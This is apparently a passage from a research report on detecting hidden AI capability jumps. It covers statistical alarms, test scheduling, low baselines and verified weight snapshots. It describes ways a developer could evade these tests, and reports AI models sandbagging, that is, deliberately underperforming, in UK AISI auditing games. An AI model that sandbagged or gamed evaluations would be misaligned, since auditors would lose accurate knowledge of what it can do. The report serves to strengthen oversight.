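In the earlier monthly example, where scores had a standard deviation of 4 points, these divergences correspond to jumps of 4 points and 0.4 points. After the smaller jump, the alarm takes almost half as long to sound as it would if nothing had changed, so an alarm is weak evidence that anything has changed.

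The table shows what happens if the auditor makes false alarms rarer and the developer shrinks the jump in response.

| False-alarm interval | Delay for a 4-point jump | Size of the adapted jump | Delay for the adapted jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tests | 7 tests | 0.40 points | 93 tests |
| 2,000 tests | 12 tests | 0.13 points | 930 tests |
| 20,000 tests | 16 tests | 0.04 points | 9,300 tests |

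The adapted jump shrinks with the square root of the false-alarm interval, and the delay stays at about 46% of the interval. If the jump shrinks faster, the delay approaches the whole interval, and the test does no better than an alarm that goes off at random. In their later paper, Ramtin and colleagues prove similar results for scores that arrive one at a time.

A smaller jump also gives the developer less. Ramtin and colleagues measure the total damage as the size of the change multiplied by the delay in detecting it. With monthly tests and a false-alarm interval of 200 months, a 4-point jump does 29 point-months of damage before the alarm, and a 0.4-point jump does 37. The worst case is a jump of about 0.9 points, which goes undetected for 47 months on average and does 43 point-months of damage. The maximum damage grows with the square root of the false-alarm interval, so making false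 alarms a hundred times rarer allows ten times as much damage.

That measure suits small monthly thefts better than it suits AI capabilities. A model that is 0.4 points better than expected is unlikely to be dangerous, however long the gain goes unnoticed. The danger comes from many such gains adding up, so a fixed reference is still the main defence.

The auditor can also use a test with more items. If all the scatter comes from sampling, the divergence grows in proportion to the number of items, and a hundred times as many items would cut the delay from 93 tests to 7. But more items do not reduce the scatter between one checkpoint and the next.

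Keeping the false-alarm interval secret would make it harder for a developer to choose a jump that evades the test. However, *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a game in which the inspector does better by announcing a strict test in advance. The announcement deters cheating if the inspector accepts enough false alarms. But the other side in that game chooses only whether to cheat, and can't make the violation smaller to fit the test. Announcing a test to a developer may therefore deter large hidden jumps while making small ones easier to plan.

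### Choosing which scores exist

A developer can also weaken a test by leaving out observations. In the earlier CUSUM example, which used ten invented scores, the alarm went off in month 8, on a score of 60. If the developer had reported a technical fault that month instead of a score, the alarm would not have gone off until month 10.

Repeating a test and choosing which result to report has a larger effect. Suppose that after the jump from 50 to 58, the developer runs the test three times a month and reports only the lowest score. The lowest of three scores averages 54.6, so the average CUSUM step falls from 2 to about 0.3.

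Anytime-valid tests solve a different problem, which is that a p-value's validity depends on whether the analyst would have kept collecting data after a different result. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the example of Bob, a data scientist who collects 5,000 results and calculates a p-value of 0.04, which would normally count as significant. If Bob would have collected more data after getting 0.055, the 0.04 is wrong, even though he never did so. An e-process stays valid regardless of what he would have done.

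This works because each bet is fair when the gambler places it, whatever the earlier results were. But the bets stop being fair if somebody removes some of the new results after looking at them.

How the test fails depends on the claim the auditor bets against. If that claim is "nothing has changed" and the developer removes high scores, false alarms become even rarer. The error guarantee still holds, but it covers only false alarms, and the test now misses more jumps.

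When a developer uses the test to show that its model is safe, removing results breaks the test's guarantee. Suppose the test is of the claim that a model succeeds on at least half of a set of dangerous tasks, and its true success rate is exactly half. A gambler who starts with one unit and bets against the claim gains 50% after each failure and loses 50% after each success. This is a fair bet, so the usual 5% limit on the chance of ever reaching 20 units applies. If the developer discards half the successes without telling the auditor, two thirds of the remaining results are failures. The gambler is then certain to reach 20 units eventually, typically after about 80 reported results, and the auditor concludes that the model is safer than it is.

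The developer may also decide when an audit ends. *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022) considers stopping decisions based on information that the test does not use. The 5% limit on false alarms covers every possible stopping time at once, so it holds even if the person who stops the test can see future results. But the auditor can't safely use the final wealth as the starting stake for another test. If a developer ended access when the auditor's wealth had reached 15, short of the 20 needed for an alarm, the auditor could not resume from 15 the next year without risking a false alarm rate above 5%.

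To prevent selection, the auditor has to decide before anyone sees the scores which observations will count. The rule might require one run on every tenth checkpoint, a log of every run, and a reason for each run the developer discards. A missing score should stay in the record as missing, so the auditor can calculate how high it might have been.

The auditor can then repeat some of the tests independently. If a developer has misreported 10 of 100 checkpoint scores, an auditor who retests 20 checkpoints at random has about a 90% chance of retesting at least one of them. This works only if the list of checkpoints is complete, which the auditor can check against the training records.

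### Fixed and random test dates

A developer that knows the test dates also knows when its model won't be tested. Air pollution monitoring gives some evidence that this matters. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors measure the air only once every six days, on a predictable schedule. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that the air was significantly worse on unmonitored days. Zou attributes this to short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at high risk of breaking the limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days.

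The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025), the internal watchdog of the US Environmental Protection Agency, also found underreported pollution. According to Oil & Gas Watch, soot rose by 9% when monitors that ran every third day were off. It also rose by about 4% when daily monitors went down, so the published schedule may not explain the whole difference. The watchdog did not find malicious behaviour at any particular site.

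An AI developer could use a stronger model internally between tests and submit a weaker one on the test date. The table compares three schedules, each averaging two tests a year. The first has tests in June and December, the second has a one-in-six chance of a test each month, and the third has a test every December and a one-in-eleven chance of a test in each other month. The last row assumes that the developer withdraws the stronger model only for tests it knows about in advance, and that any other test reveals the stronger model.

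| | June and December | One in six each month | December, plus one in eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that January to March pass untested | 100% | 58% | 75% |
| Chance that a whole year passes untested | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Longest possible wait for a test | 6 months | No limit | 12 months |
| Chance of finding the stronger model within a year | 0% | 89% | 65% |

If the developer doesn't hide a jump, the fixed schedule finds it within six months, while the one-in-six schedule takes six months on average and sometimes more than a year. But the fixed schedule never finds a model that the developer withdraws for each test. The third schedule limits the longest wait and still has a good chance of finding the hidden model.

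Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, work out the best mixture in a more general model. A firm makes a costly effort to maintain its product's quality, but the public learns the true quality only when a regulator inspects. Fixed dates encourage "window dressing", where the firm works just before an inspection and relaxes afterward. Random inspections at a constant rate are best if the regulator mainly wants to keep the firm working, while fixed dates are best if it mainly wants information, because a random inspection may come when the regulator already has a good idea of the quality.

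When both aims matter, the best policy can include a "holiday" after each inspection, a set period during which the regulator never inspects. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects immediately with some probability, and otherwise inspects at a random time, with a constant rate of inspection.

For example, suppose the reward for effort shrinks by 63% for each year until the next inspection, and the firm makes the effort only if it expects at least 60% of the reward to remain. The formulas from Varas and colleagues give several policies that are just strict enough.

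| Policy | Average time between inspections | Longest possible time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | 6.1 months | 6.1 months |
| Three-month holiday, 43% chance of an inspection when it ends, then random | 7.6 months | No limit |
| Random from the start | 8.0 months | No limit |

Random inspections need the fewest visits to keep the firm working. With fixed dates, the firm's incentive to work is barely strong enough just after an inspection and stronger than necessary just before the next one. Random inspections keep it constantly at the required level.

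An auditor who covers several AI companies could exempt recently tested companies for a set period and test the rest in random order. But the model behind this scheme assumes that an inspection reveals quality perfectly, which no capability evaluation does. A known exemption also gives a developer time to use a hidden AI model without risk of a test, so the exemption should be short or absent if concealment is the main concern.

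Other models also favour fixed dates in some circumstances. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (2023) considers a worker on a long project who may shirk. Periodic inspections are best if the worker's effort mainly speeds up a breakthrough, and random ones if it mainly delays a breakdown. In *Relational enforcement*, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) find that fixed inspection cycles can achieve the highest compliance when a firm also reports its own violations, with inspections suspended while a reported problem lasts. An AI company that reliably reports its own capability jumps may therefore need fewer surprise tests.

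### Keeping a test date secret

Keeping test dates secret helps even if the developer knows how many tests there will be. Suppose a thorough test at the end of the year will find any hidden jump, and the auditor can run one extra test before then. If the developer knows that the extra test will come halfway through the year, it can keep a jump hidden for six months by making it at the start of the year or just after the extra test.

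With a secret date, the average delay falls to 4.4 months, or 1/e of a year. Avenhaus and Krieger explain the solution, which Harvey Diamond published in 1982. The auditor draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and runs the extra test after

12 × (1 − e⁻ᵁ) months

For example, if U is 0.5, the test comes after 4.7 months. The extra test always comes within the first 7.6 months, because the year-end test already limits the delay for later jumps. The expected delay is 4.4 months for a jump at any time in those 7.6 months, so the developer gains nothing by choosing one date over another.

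Keeping the date of the extra test secret helps less if the test is unreliable. If the test misses half of all jumps and raises no false alarms, formulas in Avenhaus give an average delay of 8 months when the developer can observe the date and 7.3 months when it is secret. Improving elicitation may then help more than hiding the date.

A developer may also notice an auditor preparing a test on its servers. *Recursive inspection games* covers this situation, in which an inspector has a limited number of inspections and the inspected party can watch the inspector. Under reasonable assumptions about the rewards for cheating, the inspector's best strategy does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded. An auditor can therefore plan the remaining tests without knowing how many jumps the developer has hidden.

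### When more frequent tests add no power

More frequent tests can find a jump earlier, but they don't necessarily make the auditor more likely to find it at all. Avenhaus and Jaech (1981) studied this problem for nuclear plants in *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space*. If inspectors divide a year into several periods and measure the stock at the end of each, an operator who wants to divert a given amount of material can spread the loss so that the difference between expected and measured stock looks like ordinary measurement error in every period. Avenhaus and Jaech showed that the inspectors' best protection against the worst such pattern is to add up all the differences and test only the total.

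Each measurement between the start and end of the year then cancels out, because it closes one period and opens the next. An auditor who adds up a model's quarterly gains gets the same cancellation:

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + (S₃ − S₂) + (S₄ − S₃) = S₄ − S₀

Suppose a developer's models gain 12 points more than expected over a year, at a steady rate, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. An auditor who compares the first and last scores, with a 5% false-alarm rate, will detect the gain 88% of the time. If the auditor instead tests each quarter's 3-point gain separately and divides the 5% among the four tests, they will detect a gain at most 25% of the time.

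Testing each quarter has an advantage if the whole gain comes at once. The comparison for that quarter would detect a 12-point jump about 72% of the time. This is less than 88%, but detection could come nine months earlier. Avenhaus and colleagues describe the same conflict between a high chance of detection and early detection.

A test on the running total can raise an alarm early and still keep much of the detection power of a single test at the end. In the model plant with 60 periods, an operator removed 500 kg of plutonium in the pattern that was hardest to detect. A single test at the end detected the loss 94.5% of the time. Two tests on the running total detected it 90% and 94% of the time. Three tests for departures from the earlier record detected it only 22% to 50% of the time.

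The ranking reversed when the operator removed 50 kg over the last 40 periods. The tests on the running total then found the loss less than 10% of the time, while the best of the others almost always found it. Avenhaus and colleagues therefore recommend using one test of each type and dividing the permitted false-alarm rate between them. An AI auditor could similarly test both the total gain since a fixed reference and each new departure from the recent trend. But the plant calculations assume that the operator reports its measurements truthfully, and neither type of test corrects for a score that is too low to begin with.

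## Early measurements that read too low

An auditor with a complete series of scores can still reach the wrong conclusion if an early score was too low. The developer may have elicited only part of the model's ability, the test may have been insensitive to that ability, or the model may have underperformed.

Suppose the auditor in the first example keeps the three alarms: a level of 60, a gain of 15 points and a doubling of pace. In June the company rushes its test of the model, and the score comes out 10 points too low.

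| | Previous December | June | This December |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 48 | 62 | 70 |
| Measured score | 48 | 52 | 70 |

The June model is already above 60, but the level alarm stays off until December. For six months the company may use the model without the safeguards that the alarm should have triggered. In December the auditor measures a gain of 18 points and the gain alarm goes off, although the true gain was 8. The pace alarm goes off too, because the measured gain rose from 4 points to 18, even though progress had slowed from a true gain of 14 points to 8.

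If the company's scores had all been off by the same 10 points, the gain and pace alarms would have been right, because the error cancels when the auditor subtracts one score from another. Better testing in December corrects the level alarm but can set off false gain and pace alarms. METR raised this possibility when it suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low.

### Which alarms reward a low baseline

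A level alarm uses only the newest score, so it gives a developer a reason to understate that score but no reason to withhold older ones. The newest score later becomes the baseline, so understating it makes the baseline too low.

A low baseline makes the next gain look larger, and so more likely to trigger a gain alarm. A developer that wanted to avoid the alarm would overstate the baseline, or withhold it so that the gain couldn't be calculated. If the developer had already understated a score to stay below a level alarm, it would later have to withhold that score or keep understating new ones to avoid the gain alarm.

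A pace alarm gives developers an incentive to report a low oldest score and a high middle one. In the first example, scores of 50, 52 and 62 set off the alarm. If the developer had reported the oldest score as 47, the later gain would have been exactly twice the earlier one, and the alarm would have stayed off. If the developer withholds either the oldest or the middle score, the alarm is undefined.

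Using a level alarm and a gain alarm together gives developers less reason to understate an early score, because a score low enough to avoid the level alarm makes the gain alarm more likely to go off later. This works only if the developer can't disable the gain alarm by withholding the baseline. Withholding is also safer for the developer than understating, because an auditor who retests the old weights could expose a false score.

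### Weak elicitation

Honest developers can also get low scores by stopping a test too soon. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave recent models many more tokens than published tests usually allow and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
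| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

A developer that used the usual limit on Humanity's Last Exam in June and the new limit in December could record a gain of about 12 points even if the model had not changed. But the gains varied widely, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems.

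Keeping the limit fixed avoids this false jump but can hide a real one. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while later models generally kept improving. A low limit therefore underestimates newer models more than older ones. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at the same budgets, over a wide range of budgets. Even a high limit may be too low, since all ten models they examined on a set of hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

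Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that when two teams test two models, each using its own scaffold, the comparison mixes differences between models with differences between scaffolds. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR found elicitation made much more difference than the model version on some tasks that require a model to act over many steps.

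*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should require developers to explain why they think their elicitation was adequate. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify this for misuse, for example by giving testers more access to the model than the public will have. For a model that might cause harm on its own, testers would need to get close to the limit of its ability, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that testers have done so. A written justification would still help a later auditor, who could see how the developer obtained the baseline and repeat the method.

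### Insensitive tests

Testers usually can't let a model attempt the dangerous task, so they use a safer substitute. As Barnett and Thiergart explain, failure on the substitute is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the skill that the substitute tests. If a model can do the dangerous task without that skill, its score can stay low while the danger grows.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a mathematical model of this problem. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10. The auditor's estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high. Each level u has a test sensitivity r(u), the rate at which tests detect danger there. Once the true level has risen from a threshold y* to y, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

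exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

In their examples, the threshold is 5 and danger rises by one level per time step. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results.

| Test sensitivity | Average lag when detected | Crossings missed by level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.5 steps | almost none |
| 0.5 throughout | 1.5 steps | just under 10% |
| 2, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | just under 0.5 steps | about 10% |
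| 0.5, falling to 0.1 above level 6 | 1.27 steps | 40% |

In the last row, the total sensitivity is 0.9 (0.5 for one level plus 0.1 for each of four more), so the tests miss about 40% of crossings (e^−0.9). The average lag is shorter than in the second row only because it excludes the crossings that the tests never detect. If the threshold lies above the drop in sensitivity, the tests miss more than 80% of crossings, however sensitive they were at lower levels.

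The same formula shows how better tests can create a false jump. Suppose the AI model's true level is 10 and sensitivity falls from 2 to 0.1 above level 6. The auditor's estimate then averages 6.4. If the auditor adds tests that restore sensitivity to 2 at every level, the average rises to 9.5, although the model has not changed.

Bova and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and acknowledge that real sensitivities are hard to infer from published evaluations. They advise splitting a testing budget between dangers close to the current frontier and more severe ones. Testing only near the frontier lets the error grow, while testing only at a distant threshold gives little warning as models approach it.

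### The UK's auditing games

Sensitivity can also fall because a model underperforms. Researchers call strategic underperformance sandbagging, but a model may also underperform by accident, for example if a developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge and only hides it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how UK AISI tested whether auditors could tell when a model was scoring below its ability. A red team prepared five AI models, two of which underperformed on at least one test. A secret password restored their full performance, which showed that they still had the ability. The other three did not underperform, but two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A blue team of three or four people had to decide which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

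The rules prevented the blue team from working out which public models the five came from, because the originals' scores would have given it a baseline. The team could compare the five models only with a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The team judged one of the five models correctly, catching Oak, which underperformed only on a hacking test. It wrongly accused all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other underperformer.

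One of the honest models, Yew, was a copy of the weaker comparison model, padded to look larger. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious. An auditor without a baseline can easily make the same error by relying on a guess about what a model should score.

Prompting misled the blue team because it often improved honest models' scores as much as Cedar's. The probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

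In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It judged two of the five models correctly, still worse than chance. It now caught Cedar and cleared one honest model. But it ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking test, and so became less suspicious of Oak. The researchers later found that this training would have raised Oak's score by 35 points, probably enough to convince the team.

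### Training as a way to correct a baseline

Training a model on one correct demonstration from the test itself worked best, and restored the full performance of both underperforming models. Training on a different test also helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but it fails when a model underperforms only on selected tasks.

The method is better at removing underperformance than at detecting it, because honest models may improve too. One honest model gained 10 points on GPQA. On tic-tac-toe, one winning game took most models close to a perfect score, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves. Training can also overstate the shortfall. Oak gained 35 points from training but only 13 from the password.

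For an auditor who mainly needs a reliable baseline, removing underperformance is more useful than proving it. But the auditor should train the June and December models the same way and keep each model's scores from before and after training, so that the effect of training isn't mistaken for a capability jump.

The evidence for this method is limited. Both underperforming models came from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that models with passwords may be easier to correct than models that underperform for reasons of their own. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that correct demonstrations are hard to produce for open-ended tasks, and that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model.

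### Detection methods since the games

Auditors can also look for unusual patterns of right and wrong answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of individual test questions from the answers of up to 192 models. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones is suspicious, even if its total score looks normal.

Researchers instructed models to behave more cautiously than usual during a test, then set the check so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. The check caught 90% to 97% of cases in which a model changed its behaviour selectively, but only 35% of cases in which the change was present throughout. A model that changes all its answers in the same direction can look like an ordinary model at a different level.

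Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught 84% of these uniform cases, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of all cases. The comparison with earlier results requires a sound baseline, so it can't detect a first measurement that was already too low. The experiments measured refusals and truthfulness rather than dangerous capabilities, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that models trained to underperform may be harder to catch than models instructed to do so.

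Asking the model directly is less reliable. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about underperformance. Llama 3.3 70B, the honest model that Cedar and Oak are based on, gave falsely incriminating answers to three questions, and a smaller Llama model did so on six. Three other honest models gave none. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes extra training that helps models report what they have learned to do. Oak often reported its harmless habits alongside its underperformance, or instead of it.

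Probes have not solved the problem either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) summarises evidence that probe results vary between models and transfer poorly from one kind of deception to another.

False accusations matter more when real cases are rare. In a related experiment, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors spent 90 minutes on each record of AI safety research and estimated how likely it was that somebody had sabotaged the work. They gave a sabotaged record a higher estimate than an honest one only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If 1% of real records involved sabotage, only about 1.6% of the records they flagged would be sabotaged.

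### Athletes who fail on purpose

Sports teams have a similar problem with concussion tests. Athletes take a memory and reaction-time test before the season and repeat it after a blow to the head. A large fall from the baseline suggests an injury, so an athlete who deliberately scores low at first may be able to return to play too soon. According to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, the American football player Peyton Manning said that he did this in 2011. A low baseline helps avoid this alarm because it responds to a fall in score, unlike a gain alarm for AI, which responds to a rise.

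In *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT, Without Detection*, Schatz and Glatts (2013) asked some volunteers to do their best on a widely used concussion test and others to do badly, with or without coaching. The test's automatic flags caught 60% of the uncoached fakers and 75% of the coached ones. Adding further indicators from the same test raised these rates to 95% and 100%.

The standard flags did worse in a randomised trial by Raab, Peak and Knoderer (2019), reported in *Half of Purposeful Baseline Sandbaggers Undetected by ImPACT's Embedded Invalidity Indicators*. *Can You Outsmart the ImPACT Test?*, an earlier account of the trial, reports that first-time test takers were more likely to escape detection. This is a particular weakness for baselines, because a baseline is often an athlete's first test.

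The standard flags can also mark an honest athlete's baseline as invalid. *Influence of Special Education, ADHD, Autism, and Learning Disorders* examined the baselines of 33,772 high school athletes and found that the flags marked 7.1% as invalid. Among athletes with a neurodevelopmental disorder or a history of special education, the share ranged from 9.7% to 54.3%, depending on the criterion.

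## Storing snapshots early and testing them later

If a developer saves a snapshot, which is a copy of a model's weights from a known date, an auditor can test it later alongside the newest model. The auditor can then correct a low early score or fill in a missing one, even if there was no good test when the snapshot was saved.

### How a snapshot replaces a missing score

The procedure has four steps.

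1. The developer saves the weights at a point fixed in advance, such as the end of pretraining or the first day of internal use.
2. The developer registers a commitment to the file with the auditor. The commitment is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
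3. The developer keeps the file, along with everything needed to run it.
4. When a question comes up, the auditor checks the file against the hash, then gives the old and new models the same tasks with the same elicitation.

In the earlier example of a rushed test, the June model scored 52 although its true score was 62, and the December model scored 70. With a snapshot, the auditor can split the measured gain of 18 points into two parts:

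(December model on the new test − June snapshot on the new test) + (June snapshot on the new test − June model on the old test)

= (70 − 62) + (62 − 52) = 8 + 10

The first part is the real gain, because both models were given the same test. The second part comes entirely from better testing, because only the test changed. Without the snapshot, the auditor knows only the total, which falsely triggers the 15-point gain alarm.

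The auditor can also run a test on the June snapshot that nobody had thought of in June, with as many tasks as they like, so a small June sample no longer limits the precision. If researchers later find a better way to correct underperformance, the auditor can apply it to the snapshot. None of this is possible with only a stored score. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham could fit a trend to OpenAI's models because the company had measured all of them on the same text. A company can produce such a series only if it chose the test at the start or kept the old models.

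The comparison can still exaggerate the gain. The December model may have trained on test questions published after June, so the auditor should use unpublished ones. Testers may also have developed their prompts and tools on newer models, which would put the June snapshot at a disadvantage. "The same elicitation" should therefore mean the same effort for each model, including time to adapt the prompts, rather than identical prompts.

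### What the snapshot has to contain

The weights alone are not enough for a fair test.

| Part of the snapshot | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Weights and the code that runs them | The model does not run |
| Tokenizer | The model receives garbled text |
| Tools and scaffold, with version numbers | The score reflects different tools |
| Inference settings, such as the limit on answer length | The score reflects a different budget |
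| Place in the training run: date, stage and computing power used so far | The auditor cannot place the score on a trend |
| Answers to some fixed prompts, recorded on the day of saving | The auditor cannot tell whether the model still runs as it did |

To check how the developer made the snapshot, an auditor has to repeat some of the training, which takes more information. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists what a checkpoint needs for this purpose. The list includes the position in the learning-rate schedule, the place in the training data, the state of the random-number generator, and the optimizer's running averages, which help determine how far each weight moves. If any of these is missing, the repeated training can take a different path, even if the weights look plausible.

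A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A typical training state adds a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages for each weight, all at four bytes per number, which brings the total to 14 terabytes. If storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping the weights alone costs $480 a year and keeping the full training state costs $3,360. Storage cost is therefore a weak objection to keeping a few snapshots, but a stronger one to keeping a complete training record.

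### How far apart to save them

If the auditor needs a June baseline and the last snapshot is from March, the baseline leaves out three months of progress. The error is at most the pace of progress multiplied by the time between snapshots. The best models on Epoch AI's capability index have been improving by 14 points a year.

| Time between snapshots | Largest error at 14 points a year | Largest error if the pace doubles |
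|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| 6 months | 7 points | 14 points |
| 12 months | 14 points | 28 points |

When snapshots are saved on fixed dates, the error is largest when progress is fastest, which is when the auditor most needs a good baseline. OpenAI's pretraining loss is an extreme case, where consecutive quarterly snapshots would have differed by 0.0055 at the pace before February 2026 and by 0.039 at the pace afterwards. To keep the difference at 0.0055, OpenAI would have had to save a snapshot every 13 days.

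Developers can instead space snapshots by computing power, for example by saving one each time the total used in a training run doubles. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that loss falls at best logarithmically as computing power grows, so each doubling should bring a similar or smaller improvement. If ten times as much computing power adds 20 points to a score, a doubling adds about 6. A hundredfold increase in computing power takes fewer than seven doublings, so a run needs only a few snapshots.

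This rule misses gains from better training methods, which may need little extra computing power. A developer could therefore save a snapshot at every doubling or every three months, whichever comes first, and at the end of each training stage.

An ability may still appear suddenly between two snapshots. The auditor will detect the jump by comparing the two, but won't know exactly when it happened. If the developer has kept the checkpoints in between, the auditor can test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the jump, and so on. Six tests are enough to find which of 64 intervals contains the jump, provided the ability doesn't disappear again.

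### What a snapshot is worth

A snapshot is valuable if it might prevent a wrong decision. Suppose a new model's score suggests a jump, and its developer has to decide whether to delay the release and add safeguards. A delay costs $30 million. Releasing the model immediately causes $200 million of harm on average if the jump is real, and none if it isn't. The auditor thinks there is a 30% chance the jump is real.

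Without a snapshot, delaying the release is the better choice, because it costs $30 million, while releasing the model has an expected cost of $60 million. With a snapshot, the auditor can retest the old model first. Suppose the retest detects 90% of real jumps and falsely detects one in 10% of cases without a jump, and the developer delays only if the retest detects a jump.

| What happens | Chance | Cost |
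|---|---|---|
| The jump is real and the retest finds it | 27% | $30 million |
| The jump is real and the retest misses it | 3% | $200 million |
| There is no jump but the retest reports one | 7% | $30 million |
| There is no jump and the retest reports none | 63% | $0 |

The expected cost is now $16.2 million, a saving of $13.8 million. If the retest itself costs $500,000, the net saving is $13.3 million.

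The developer has to keep the snapshot before it knows whether anyone will need it. Security matters much more to this decision than the price of storage, which is about $3,400 a year. If the extra copy adds a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a theft that would cost $1 billion, the expected cost of theft is $100,000 a year. Keeping the snapshot is worthwhile if the chance of needing it in a given year is above about 0.8%. If the chance of theft were 1 in 1,000, the chance of needing the snapshot would have to be above 7.5%.

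The snapshot is worth nothing if the retest can't change the decision. With these numbers, the developer should release the model whatever the retest result if the chance of a real jump is below about 2%, and delay release whatever the result if the chance is above about 61%.

Whether a snapshot is worth storing also depends on who pays for the harm. If the developer expects to pay only $20 million of the $200 million, it will save money by releasing the model even when the retest shows a jump. The snapshot is then worthless to the developer but may still be valuable to the public, which gives regulators a reason to require one.

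### Proving that the file still exists

A developer could register the hash of a snapshot file in June and delete the file in July. Asking for the hash again would not reveal the deletion, because the developer could repeat the old one. The auditor has to ask for something that only someone who still has the file can supply.

*Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) summarises such tests, which researchers developed for cloud storage. In provable data possession, which Ateniese and colleagues introduced, the owner attaches a tag to each block of a file before uploading it. The owner can later pick some blocks at random and require the storage company to calculate a short answer from them. Proofs of retrievability go further by guaranteeing that the company holds enough data to recover the whole file. Juels and Kaliski achieved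 this with hidden check blocks and error-correcting codes, which can rebuild a file from an incomplete copy.

An AI developer owns the weights and also stores them, so if it made the secret tags itself, it could forge the answers. The auditor could make the tags instead, but would need access to the weights.

A hash tree avoids this problem. The developer cuts the file into blocks and hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash is left, which it registers. To show that it still has a certain block, it supplies the block and the hashes that connect it to the registered hash. For a file of two million blocks, it supplies 21 hashes.

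If 1% of the blocks are missing, an auditor who asks for 459 random blocks has a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. The auditor would see only about 0.02% of the weights. A few missing blocks could escape notice, but the developer could rebuild them if it had stored the file with an error-correcting code.

Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Regular proofs of this kind would let outsiders check that Anthropic still holds the registered files.

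### Decoys and cherry-picked files

A hash proves that a file has not changed since June, but not that it contained the right model. A developer could register a weak model or a file of random numbers and store it unchanged for years.

The registration date limits what a developer can gain by registering a false snapshot. The developer can't register an ability in June that it only achieves in December, so a false snapshot can be weaker than its best June model but not stronger. A weak baseline makes the later gain look larger, which would set off a gain alarm rather than hide a jump. A false snapshot is more useful against a pace alarm, because a weak oldest snapshot makes early progress look faster and can hide a later acceleration.

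A developer could also register several files in June and later hand over whichever one suits it. The auditor can prevent this by accepting only one file for each scheduled snapshot.

The simplest check against a decoy is for the auditor to send the June model random prompts while people are using it and keep the answers. The snapshot later has to reproduce those answers closely. *Sable* (2026) offers a stronger check, a mathematical proof that an answer came from registered weights. But the current version reveals the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

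*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using secure enclaves, protected parts of a computer that run only code both sides have approved. An enclave could show that the model under test is the one the company uses, without revealing the model. The paper warns that current chips may not be secure enough against government hackers.

### Training transcripts

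If the auditor could not query the June model at the time, the developer can support its snapshot with a training transcript, which Shavit defines as a record of the training data, the settings and a series of checkpoints. An auditor can use the transcript to check whether the training it describes would have produced the snapshot.

Shavit also proposes a way to stop developers from inventing transcripts. Software built into AI chips would copy the weights in the chip's memory at random times and record a hash. The developer would later have to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. The times have to be random because a developer that knew them could load false weights just beforehand. Each chip holds only a slice of a large model, so an auditor could not test capabilities on these copies. The auditor would instead test the full checkpoints in the transcript and use the on-chip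 hashes to confirm that the checkpoints are genuine.

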